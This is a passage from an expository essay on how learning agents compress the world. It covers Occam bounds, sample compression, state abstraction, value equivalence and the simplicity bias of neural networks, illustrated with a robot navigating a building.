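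Even the endgame tables combine storage with heavy compression. They hold 400 trillion positions in twenty terabytes, which is less than half a bit each, whereas a separate entry for win, draw or loss would need about 1.6 bits. The rules of chess and the backwards procedure are a much shorter description, since they fit into a few pages of code that would regenerate all the tables on a large enough computer. The tables take up far more space than this code but save the time needed to run it.

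### Why a learner needs a bias

The people who fill in a chess endgame table already know the rules, and the programmers in Block's thought experiment already know how to hold a conversation. But an agent that has to learn from examples can only tabulate what it has seen, and that table is no help in new situations.

Suppose the door of the robot's vault depends on 20 lamps instead of 100, which gives 2^20 patterns, or about a million. The robot has seen half a million of them and knows whether the door opened for each. For any pattern it has not seen, the door opens under exactly half of the rules that fit its observations. If all rules are equally likely, no method can predict the unseen cases better than a coin toss. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, usually credited to the computer scientist David Wolpert. A learner that does better than chance under some rules must do worse under others,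 and the gains and losses cancel over all the rules.

Like Harwood and colleagues' result, the theorem treats all possibilities as equally likely. To do better than chance, a learner needs an inductive bias (a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others) and a world that suits this bias. The theorem does not require the bias to favour short rules. The reason for favouring them comes from counting the rules a learner has to choose between.

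### How many examples a short rule needs

Aaronson describes a 1984 theorem by Leslie Valiant on how many examples a learner needs before it can trust a rule that fits them all. The theorem applies when the learner considers only rules that it can write in K bits, in a language chosen before it sees any data, and one of these rules is correct.

Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K rules, so the probability that even one bad rule fits every example is below 2^K × e^(−εm). This is no greater than δ, the risk the learner is willing to take, as long as

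m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The formula is often called the Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. For an error of 5% and a risk of 1%, a rule of 1,000 bits needs about 14,000 examples. The number of possible situations does not appear in the formula, so 14,000 examples are enough whether the door depends on 20 lamps or 100. With 100 lamps, the robot would have seen about one pattern in 10^26 and would still predict at least 95% of new patterns correctly.

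A full table for 20 lamps has K = 2^20, so the formula gives a bound of about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million patterns. That many examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be needed. A robot that remembered what it had seen and tossed a coin for everything else would reach an error of 5% after about 2.4 million random observations, many of them repeats. By then it would have seen nine-tenths of the patterns, so it would have succeeded by memorising what it saw, without generalising.

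The proof works for any language the learner uses to describe rules. It would still apply if the "short rules" were 2^1,000 tables picked at random, each given a 1,000-bit name, but the correct rule would almost certainly not be among them. Aaronson discusses a related puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language with words for grue and its opposite but none for green, "all emeralds are green" is a more complicated hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue". Aaronson replies that a change of vocabulary usually lengthens descriptions by a modest factor, which matters less as problems get larger. He considers it a fact about the world that green suits it better than grue. The Occam bound is likewise useful only if the world follows a rule that is short in the learner's own language. For a neural network, that language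 is whatever its architecture and training make easy to express.

The bound has two other limitations that matter for agents. It does not provide a way to find a rule that fits, and the search may take impossibly long. It also assumes that new situations come from the same source as the training examples, which Aaronson considers the most serious drawback. A bank that screens borrowers like its past ones meets this condition reasonably well, but a physicist predicting an unprecedented phenomenon does not. "Coverage" here means the range of situations that the training process samples from, and the bound would guarantee nothing for a robot that moved to another building.

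### From successful learning back to compression

The Occam bound shows that a short rule which fits enough data will generalise. The premise about coverage depends on the converse, that a learner which generalises has compressed something. Learning theorists have proved several results in this direction, each under certain conditions.

Counting bits is too crude a measure for some rules. A thermostat might turn the heater on below some temperature t, where t can be any real number. Writing t exactly could take infinitely many bits, but the rule is easy to learn approximately. The usual replacement is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class of rules includes a rule for every combination of answers. The thermostat's class has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold turns the heater on at the higher of two temperatures and off at the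 lower. The class of all tables for 20 lamps has a VC dimension of 2^20. Aaronson explains that a class can be learned from a finite number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Board and Pitt proved one converse in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992). For certain classes of rules, if an efficient learner exists, then so does an efficient method of finding a rule that fits all the examples and whose size grows more slowly than their number. The result applies to classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule produces another rule of the same class, without making it much longer than the list requires. Decision trees, logical circuits and computer programs qualify, but rectangles do not, because a rectangle with a hole in it is no longer a rectangle.

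*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) recounts the proof, which uses the learner as a compressor. Suppose the robot has a million examples of the 100-lamp door, and the learner is run on random draws from them with the error required to be below 0.001. Its rule is then wrong on fewer than 1,000 of the million examples, and a list of these exceptions corrects it. At 100 bits per pattern, the list takes less than 100,000 bits, under a tenth of the space needed to record a million answers. Requiring a smaller error would shorten the list, but it would also allow the learner more running time and so might produce a longer rule. Board and Pitt choose the error so that neither the list nor the rule grows as fast as the data. In their version, the size of the result also depended on the accepted risk of failure, and Keinath-Esmail removed this dependence.

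*Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proves a converse that does not need exception lists. It measures compression by how many training examples a learner must keep to recover the answers to all the others. Suppose a radio signal covers a rectangular block of rooms, and the robot has recorded whether it had a signal in each of many rooms. It needs to keep only the records for the northernmost, southernmost, easternmost and westernmost rooms with a signal. The smallest rectangle around those four gives the right answer for every room the robot visited. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 that any class with a compression scheme of this kind is learnable, and asked whether every learnable class has one.

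Moran and Yehudayoff proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, the labels of a training set can be recovered from a subset of its examples and a short note, and that the size of this subset is at most exponential in d, however large the original set. The proof starts from the fact that, however the examples are weighted, a small group of them is enough to train a rule that is right on two-thirds of the total weight. By a theorem from game theory, there is then a mixture of such rules in which at least two-thirds are right about each example. A limited number of rules drawn from this mixture can therefore label every example correctly by majority vote. Storing these rules requires only the small groups that trained them and a note of which examples belong to which group.

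*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number from exponential to about d² log² d, using a proof that an AI system found autonomously. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) showed that the reconstructed rule can always belong to the original class, though only with an exponential bound. It is still unknown whether a number proportional to d would be enough.

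These schemes compress less than the word suggests. They require yes-or-no answers and a class containing a rule that fits every example, and whoever reconstructs the answers must already know the class. Cai and colleagues point out that their bound limits the size of the compressed form but not the computation needed to produce or use it. For the class of all tables on 20 lamps, the guaranteed size is larger than the number of patterns, so no saving is guaranteed. The converses also concern what is possible for a class of rules, so a particular network could generalise well and still hold its rule in a needlessly large form, mixed with a lot of memorised detail.

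A cruder argument comes closer to supporting the premise. Anyone with the training program, its random seed and the training data could run the training again and obtain the same network, so those three things completely describe the network, however many weights it has. For the door with 100 lamps, 14,000 examples take about 1.4 million bits. If the trained network predicts the door correctly for nearly all of the 2^100 patterns, this description also gives a close approximation to the full table and is roughly 10^24 times shorter. The argument holds for any training method, even one with no bias towards simplicity. But it shows only that a network is no more complex than its training program, seed and data combined, and the training data of a modern AI system can fill many disks.

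### How complex a general predictor must be

Broad coverage also requires a minimum amount of complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that read a sequence one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Its data, time and memory are unlimited. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have complexity greater than n − c, where c does not depend on n.

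The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's complexity must be greater than n − c.

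A predictor of about this size exists. Legg describes one that runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce another bit, so the predictor must store the number that keep going, which accounts for most of its length. Its total length is at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant, for a predictor that can learn the output of any of up to 2^1,001 programs. It is much shorter than a list of those programs, but it would be far too slow to use.

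The minimum applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to the limit, including the one designed to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. Legg gives the example of a predictor that always guesses 0, which learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however long and disordered its beginning. A slightly better predictor can learn any repeating pattern by reading it from the data. A short learning algorithm may therefore do well in a complicated world if it can learn the complicated parts from observation. But it will fail on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, so no simple algorithm can learn everything, even in a world where everything has a short description.

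The premise about coverage therefore holds only relative to the size of the table. If an agent's world contains many separate regularities, or many facts that don't follow from any rule, even the shortest accurate model of it could be very large.

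## Acting well with a model that leaves most of the world out

An agent can act well in a world that has no short description, as long as its success depends on only a small part of that world. It can save memory by accepting some errors, by ignoring details that don't affect its decisions, or by checking things when it needs them instead of remembering or predicting them. Ignoring irrelevant details usually saves far more memory than accepting errors.

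### Accepting errors and ignoring details

Suppose each of the robot's 100 rooms has wallpaper with 10,000 squares, each black or white at random. The wallpaper then contains a million random bits, and by the counting argument the robot almost certainly cannot store them all in much less than a million bits.

Letting the robot be wrong about 11% of the squares at best cuts the memory it needs by about half. It could remember 78% of the squares and guess the rest, since half of its guesses would be right, but that takes 780,000 bits. The best possible method takes about 500,000. It uses a fixed list of patterns, chosen so that any wallpaper differs from some pattern on the list in at most 11% of its squares, and the robot stores only that pattern's number. Each pattern is close enough to about 2^500,000 of the 2^1,000,000 possible wallpapers, so the list needs about 2^500,000 patterns, and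 storing a pattern's number takes about 500,000 bits.

For an error rate e, the model needs 1 − H(e) bits per random bit, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The formula comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study compression with errors. A robot that got 40% of the squares wrong, little better than guessing, would still need about 29,000 bits.

Now suppose only one square in each room matters, because it is black when the floor is too slippery for the robot. The robot needs to remember 100 bits, one for each room. If the important square is in a different random place in each room, remembering where it is takes about 13 more bits per room, for a total of about 1,430. The other 999,900 squares take up no memory, and ignoring them never causes a mistake. Letting the robot be wrong about 11% of the squares that matter would save only another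 50 bits, and it would sometimes slip.

### Looking again instead of predicting

If the robot can see the important square from the doorway, it doesn't need to store its colour. Rodney Brooks based a method of building robots on this idea. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he wrote that "it turns out to be better to use the world as its own model".

Most roboticists at the time built machines that used their sensors to update a central model, planned with the model and then carried out the plan. Brooks instead used layers that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. In one early robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third steered it towards distant places. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm reached out when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something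 broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The hand received no message that a can was there, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

Brooks opposed the all-purpose model that traditional AI expected, which tracks every object over time and stores knowledge independently of how the robot acquired it. He accepted partial models that held only what one layer needed. A later historical study, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics often took him to be against any representation of the world.

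Looking again works when the information is still there and the agent can get to it in time. A robot that has to choose between two long corridors cannot see whether the floor is slippery at the far end of either. Looking again also can't help after a mistake that can't be undone, such as rolling over the edge of a staircase. The bets that Richens and colleagues use to extract a world model rule out looking again as well, because the robot has to commit with its first move, before it has tried the door.

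### States that an agent can treat as the same

A state abstraction sorts states into groups so that an agent can choose its actions knowing only the group. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified state abstractions in 2006 by what the states in a group must have in common. The strictest kind requires each action to have the same reward, and the same probability of leading to each group, from every state in the group. A looser kind requires only that each action leads to the same total future reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The loosest requires only that the states share a best action.

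If the robot only has to reach the northernmost row, rooms in the same row are interchangeable, because moving north works 90% of the time from each of them and moving east or west never changes the row. The robot can treat each row as one state, which shrinks its model from 40,000 probabilities to 10 × 4 × 10 = 400. If the goal is the north-east corner, rooms in the same row may have to stay separate. In the second row from the top, the easternmost room is one move from the goal and the westernmost is ten.

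Grouping states that share only a best action can go wrong when the agent has to plan. Going north might be best both in a room next to the goal and in one far from it. A robot that already had the right policy could follow it without telling these rooms apart, but one planning a route would not know which to head for. Li, Walsh and Littman showed that stricter kinds of grouping always preserve the best policy, but that this one, the loosest, sometimes does not.

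Finding a good grouping can be hard. If the robot may group rooms whose values differ by less than 1, rooms worth 5.1 and 5.9 can share a group, and so can rooms worth 5.9 and 6.7, but all three cannot. There may be a huge number of ways to resolve such overlaps, and Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved that finding the smallest abstraction is NP-hard. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduces "transitive" abstractions, and a computer can find the best transitive abstraction efficiently. For example, the robot can round every value up to a whole number and group the rooms that round to the same number.

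A model can also be wrong about what will happen without leading to worse plans. Planning programs often evaluate a policy by guessing the value v(s) of every state s and repeatedly improving the guesses. Each improvement, called a Bellman update, replaces v(s) with the average of r + γv(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

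For example, a lift might take the robot from the basement to the west or east end of the southernmost row, with equal chances. If the robot only needs to reach the northernmost row, both ends are equally good, so a model in which the lift always goes to the west end produces exactly the right updates. The model's error is 0.5, which makes it a very poor world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. If the goal is instead the north-east corner, the east end is worth more, so the model undervalues the lift.

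Grimm and colleagues also prove that a learner with limited capacity can do worse by trying to fit every transition as closely as possible, because it may end up with an approximate model when it had room for one that was exactly right for its purposes. They cite MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, as a success of training for value equivalence instead. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but its training does not require it to reconstruct the board or the screen. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models trained for value equivalence can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity.

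### Predicting the large scale without the small scale

The wallpaper is easy to ignore because it never affects anything else. Many real details do have effects, which can spread until they change everything. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after a million steps with much less work than computing every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated whether the large-scale behaviour of such processes might still be predictable in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

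Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the simplest cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. To coarse-grain a rule, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards some information. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the symbols exactly, with one step of the new rule for every N steps of the old. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules.

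Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours were 001, 100 or 111, and 0 otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with 1 if all three were 1, and with 0 otherwise. The blocks follow a very simple rule, in which a block is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now, so large patches of ones shrink steadily from both ends. One can predict whether a block will be all ones after 3,000 steps just by checking whether it and the 1,000 blocks on either side were all ones at the start. Changing a few cells can alter the exact pattern over an ever larger area, but the prediction stays the same unless the change creates or destroys a block of ones.

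Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld say rule 110 is irreducible because it can carry out any computation, but the predictable behaviour they found in it was trivial: the sequence 01010 can be present at the start but never appears later. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, a 14-symbol automaton that can also carry out any computation. When they filled the unused entries in its table with instructions to leave the cell unchanged, they found a coarse description in which nothing ever changes. This description correctly predicts that three kinds of structure will persist and omits everything more complicated.

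The longer paper also covers rule 184, a simple model of traffic. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld recorded only the number of cars in each pair of cells. The resulting rule doesn't track individual cars, but it predicts where there will be empty road, moving traffic and jams, which is most of what a driver planning a journey wants to know.

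Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and that observers choose among them according to their interests. An agent therefore benefits only if its goals depend on something it can predict with one of these descriptions. A robot whose task depended on one particular cell under rule 110 would probably have to simulate everything that could affect that cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld also could not coarse-grain 16 rules, including the random-looking rule 30, and did not know whether larger blocks would have helped.

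### Worlds that are always bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that the world is much bigger than the agent, however large the agent becomes. The agent can't store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. They argue that it should keep revising them as its circumstances change instead of looking for one final policy. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing which information to take in, keep and discard.

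Suppose the robot can remember only 100 rooms but works in a building of 10,000, spending a week in each wing of 100 rooms. If it memorises the first wing and then stops learning, its memory is useless from the second week on. If it replaces its memories as it moves, it can do well in every wing after exploring it briefly. Over 100 weeks it will have used information about all 10,000 rooms without ever modelling more than 100 at once.

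Even if a model covering a vast number of situations must be short, the robot doesn't need to compress them into a single model, because it covers them one after another. It does badly at the start of each week, which is acceptable only where early mistakes do little harm.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the hypothesis precise by treating the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life. The grid's rules fit in a few lines, but no finite pattern can store the grid's full state, which can grow without limit. A world can therefore be too big for its agents to represent in full, even if its laws are highly compressible.

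Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity, which rewards an agent for behaviour that becomes more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. By this measure, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This is weak evidence that agents with ordinary goals need to keep learning, because the objective itself rewards constant change. A thermostat, for example, can do its job for years without learning anything. The experiments give better evidence on whether networks can keep learning when they need to. Standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear functions between layers, sustained more of it as they got larger.

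### Models of only some actions

An agent's model can also leave out actions that the agent has no reason to take. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) define an affordance as a state paired with an action that is likely to have its intended result in that state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. They call a world model partial if it predicts only the results of affordances.

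Their theorem adapts the result that general agents contain full transition models. They assume that an agent's chance of success is at most ζ below the best achievable on tasks of up to n steps, with a probability of at most δ that it falls short of this standard on any given task. They prove that its choices then reveal the transition probabilities of its affordances, with a typical error of at most

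½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ).

For n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, this is about 0.055. If δ is 0.01, the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than one in 2,500. The agent may know nothing about what happens when it reaches for a block across the room. But for the actions the model covers, it still predicts the complete next state, so the theorem doesn't show that the model can leave out irrelevant details such as wallpaper.

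Leaving out actions also makes planning faster. If only one sequence of L actions solves a task and each step offers n actions, random search needs n^L attempts on average. For a sequence of five, that is 3.2 million attempts with 20 actions, but 1,024 if the agent considers only four of them at each step. However, the search will never succeed if the solution includes an excluded action. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try excluded actions, and they give a method for adjusting how often. With this method, finding a sequence of five takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as it would with the best frequency for that task.

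One experiment compared partial and full models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. In the full version, a language model predicted the result of any action the search tried. In the partial version, a language model first listed the actions that seemed possible, and the search considered only those. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated attempts, the full version never found a successful sequence and did not finish the task within ten steps. The partial version found one after 2.75 attempts on average and finished in five steps. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 for the partial version and −0.84 for the full one, although these averages come from only four runs and the partial version's results varied widely.

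The experiment is evidence that an agent plans better when it queries its model about fewer actions, but it doesn't show that the agent can manage with a smaller model, because a full-sized language model made the predictions in both versions. The partial version also depended on a good list of actions. When Khetarpal and colleagues used a program to generate a correct list, the robot finished the three-block task in two steps. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, errors in the list caused the search to fail badly.

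### Agents that might receive any goal

All these simplifications depend on knowing what the agent will have to do. An agent that must be ready for any goal cannot know in advance which details to drop. Grimm and colleagues prove a formal version of this: as the set of policies and value functions the model must handle grows, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left.

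In the robot's building, a value function gives 400 equations, one for each room and action. Ten independent functions give 4,000 equations, which leave up to 36,000 of the 40,000 transition probabilities undetermined. A hundred independent functions determine them all. A robot that might have to reach any of the 100 rooms could easily have a hundred such functions, so even a modest range of goals can require a complete map. But the value functions for these goals are the same for every wallpaper pattern, so the robot never has to predict the wallpaper, however many such goals it has.

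The important factor is therefore how much the goals differ in the information they need. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues measure a task's complexity by how many bits about its state an agent needs in order to act optimally. For example, an agent needs no information if two rewards are both to its right, because it can always go right, but it needs one bit to decide which way to go if one reward is to the left and the other to the right.

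Turner and colleagues simulated agents on a 3 × 3 grid where a goal could appear in either of two places, and reduced the information available to the agents. The agents tended to specialise in one goal when it was easier to reach or came up more often, and hedged by choosing directions at random when the two were equally attainable. Goals that needed similar actions interfered with each other much less, so an agent with little memory can pursue many goals if the goals depend on the same distinctions.

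The usual reply to the objection is that real agents face a limited range of goals. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise with abstractions guaranteed to hold for tasks from a given distribution. An agent could therefore learn from past tasks what it can safely ignore, but the guarantee applies only if future tasks come from the same distribution.

Goals outside the usual range can be easy to state. Asking for the colour of one wallpaper square takes about 20 bits, enough to pick out one square in a million, but a robot that had to answer any such question from memory would need to store a million bits, one for each square. If one errand in a thousand is such a question, a robot that ignores the wallpaper and guesses will fail one errand in 2,000 because of it. That hardly affects its average performance, the measure used in Nayebi's theorem, but the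 robot cannot meet the guarantee in Richens and colleagues' theorem for any failure rate below one half, because that guarantee covers every goal. Average performance can also be misleading when a rare goal is especially important. A robot that has discarded details it needs can recover them only if they are still there to look at.

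## The bias of neural networks towards simple functions

The third premise of the argument is that trained neural networks find short descriptions where they exist. Training does not directly require this, since a network could also reduce its training error to zero by memorising the examples.

### The puzzle of large networks

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment that showed how much neural networks can memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of photographs with random ones. Ordinary image-recognition networks learned to give nearly every training image its random label, although there was no pattern to find. Trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new images, and did only slightly worse without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

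Training can therefore reach a large set of rules, since a small set could not contain one for every random labelling. This means we cannot explain why networks generalise by applying the Occam bound to a small set of reachable rules. Making a network larger can even reduce its error on new data. As the network grows, this error often falls, rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

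If seven lamps, each on or off, determine whether the robot's vault door opens, there are 128 lamp patterns and 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. After the robot has seen what the door does for 64 of the patterns, about 2 × 10^19 rules still fit. A network that can represent all of these rules could learn any of them, and the puzzle is why it so often learns one that also predicts the unseen patterns well.

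### Random networks on seven bits

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions of this size, which take seven bits and return yes or no. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, with more than 10,000 weights, and could represent all 2^128 functions. Before training, they set the weights at random, recorded the network's answers to all 128 inputs, and repeated this 100 million times. The probability that an untrained network computes a function f, written P(f), is the share of weight settings that produce f.

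If all functions were equally likely, 100 million samples would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, Mingard and colleagues used a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. They wrote a function's 128 answers in a fixed order and measured how far repeated stretches allowed the string to be shortened. With K(f) as this measure, the probabilities roughly obeyed the bound

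P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, so a function that is ten bits more complex can be at most about a thousandth as likely.

The theory of Kolmogorov complexity gives a reason to expect something like this. The best code for the functions that random networks compute would use log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. Together with a description of the network and how its weights are chosen, those bits fully describe f, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. This rearranges into a bound of the same form. But the bound is only an upper limit, and a learner that chose functions uniformly at random would satisfy it too. The constant could also be large compared with 128 bits. The experiment was therefore needed to show that simple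 functions are common.

The stand-in also misses some kinds of simplicity. A short program can produce a pseudorandom table, but the table gets a high complexity score because it has few repeated stretches. Mingard and colleagues note that other measures of complexity give similar results, but no practical measure can detect every short program.

### How strong the bias has to be

A network that favours simple functions may still be unlikely to compute one, because there are so few of them. By the counting argument, the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about a million functions with a complexity of 20 bits and about 10^30 with a complexity of 100 bits. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute some function with a complexity of 20 bits as some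 function with a complexity of 100 bits. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern in networks with small initial weights.

If the bias were slightly weaker, complex functions would together be more likely than simple ones. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions of 100 bits would together be 256 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. If it fell as 2^(−0.5K), they would be about a trillion times as likely.

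Earlier studies had found a similar bias but could not change it much, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalised. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing their network's initial weights from a wider bell curve, increasing its width from 1 to 8. Each unit in the network passed its input through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer in such a network, and the output becomes erratic. At a width of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that a random network nearly always computed a complex one.

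They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on those, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 different starting points. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made considerably fewer errors. They typically learned a function simpler than the correct one, while the networks with large initial weights typically learned one that was too complex. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit the 64 examples did no better than guessing. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. By the no-free-lunch theorem, some failures of this kind are inevitable.

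In another test, with 100 training inputs, they discarded every solution more complex than a chosen limit. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the correct function. As the limit rose further, the errors of the learner that picked at random increased linearly, as the Occam bound would suggest, because the number of bits needed to specify a function also increases linearly. The errors of the strongly biased network hardly changed, because it almost never used the complex functions available to it. It therefore got most of the benefit of a small set of functions without being restricted to such a set.

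Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied how often random networks produced functions of each complexity by the probability that such functions fit the training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for three target functions. In this small setting, then, gradient descent seems to find each function that fits the examples with a probability roughly proportional to how often random weights produce it.

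The evidence from larger problems is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger initial weights again led to more errors on new images, as did extra layers. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which made the correct function more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. They could not calculate the probabilities for networks this large, so they argued from the similarity of the results that the same mechanism was at work.

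Mingard, Rees and colleagues intend their theory to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why some designs do better than others. In an earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably came from biases "well beyond just simplicity".

### Volume and architecture

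One explanation for the bias is that many more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complex one. Suppose a function needs only ten of the thousand units in a layer. If the connections leading out of the other 990 are close to zero, the connections leading into them can have almost any values without affecting the output. A function that needs all thousand units leaves much less freedom. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Small networks can directly encode small logical circuits, although a narrow network is not the same as a short program.

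In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis. They argued that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't, so gradient descent is more likely to land on one that generalises. If this is right, even a learner that tried random weights until it found some that fitted would generalise. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with a probability of 2^−20. The learner would need about a million tries, and about as many examples as a learner choosing from a list of a million rules. By the Occam bound, about 370 examples are enough to keep the risk of an error above 5% to 1%, however many weights the network has.

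The share of possible weight settings that produce simple functions depends on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave random weights to networks of many designs and measured how complex their outputs were. Their measures included compressibility and how rapidly the output varied with the input. Networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, almost always computed simple functions, however deep the network and however large its weights. In networks made of tanh units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Making a ReLU unit's weights and biases ten times larger makes its output ten times larger but doesn't change its shape, while a tanh unit scaled up this way acts almost like an on-off switch.

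Two other standard components help keep functions simple. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use both. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tend to produce simple sequences.

Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have no built-in preference for simplicity. They built a network from fixed sine waves that gave equal weight to high and low frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but they describe it as "practically useless" because it had no bias towards any level of complexity. Engineers have probably adopted ReLU and similar components partly because networks without them generalised badly. The premise about short descriptions is therefore a claim about designs that people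 have selected, and may not be true of others.

### What gradient descent adds

Experiments on the volume hypothesis have seemed to contradict each other. In 2024 Peleg and Hein tried random weights until a network fitted its training set of up to 32 examples, and it generalised worse than one trained by gradient descent. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, used much more data and found that typical solutions often generalised at least as well as those found by gradient descent.

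Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They couldn't check every setting of the weights, so they estimated how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The more it has to steer away from a combination to visit all of them equally often, the more common that combination is. The table gives results for their basic network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with ten categories each.

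| Pictures | Training examples | Test accuracy of a typical perfect fit | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

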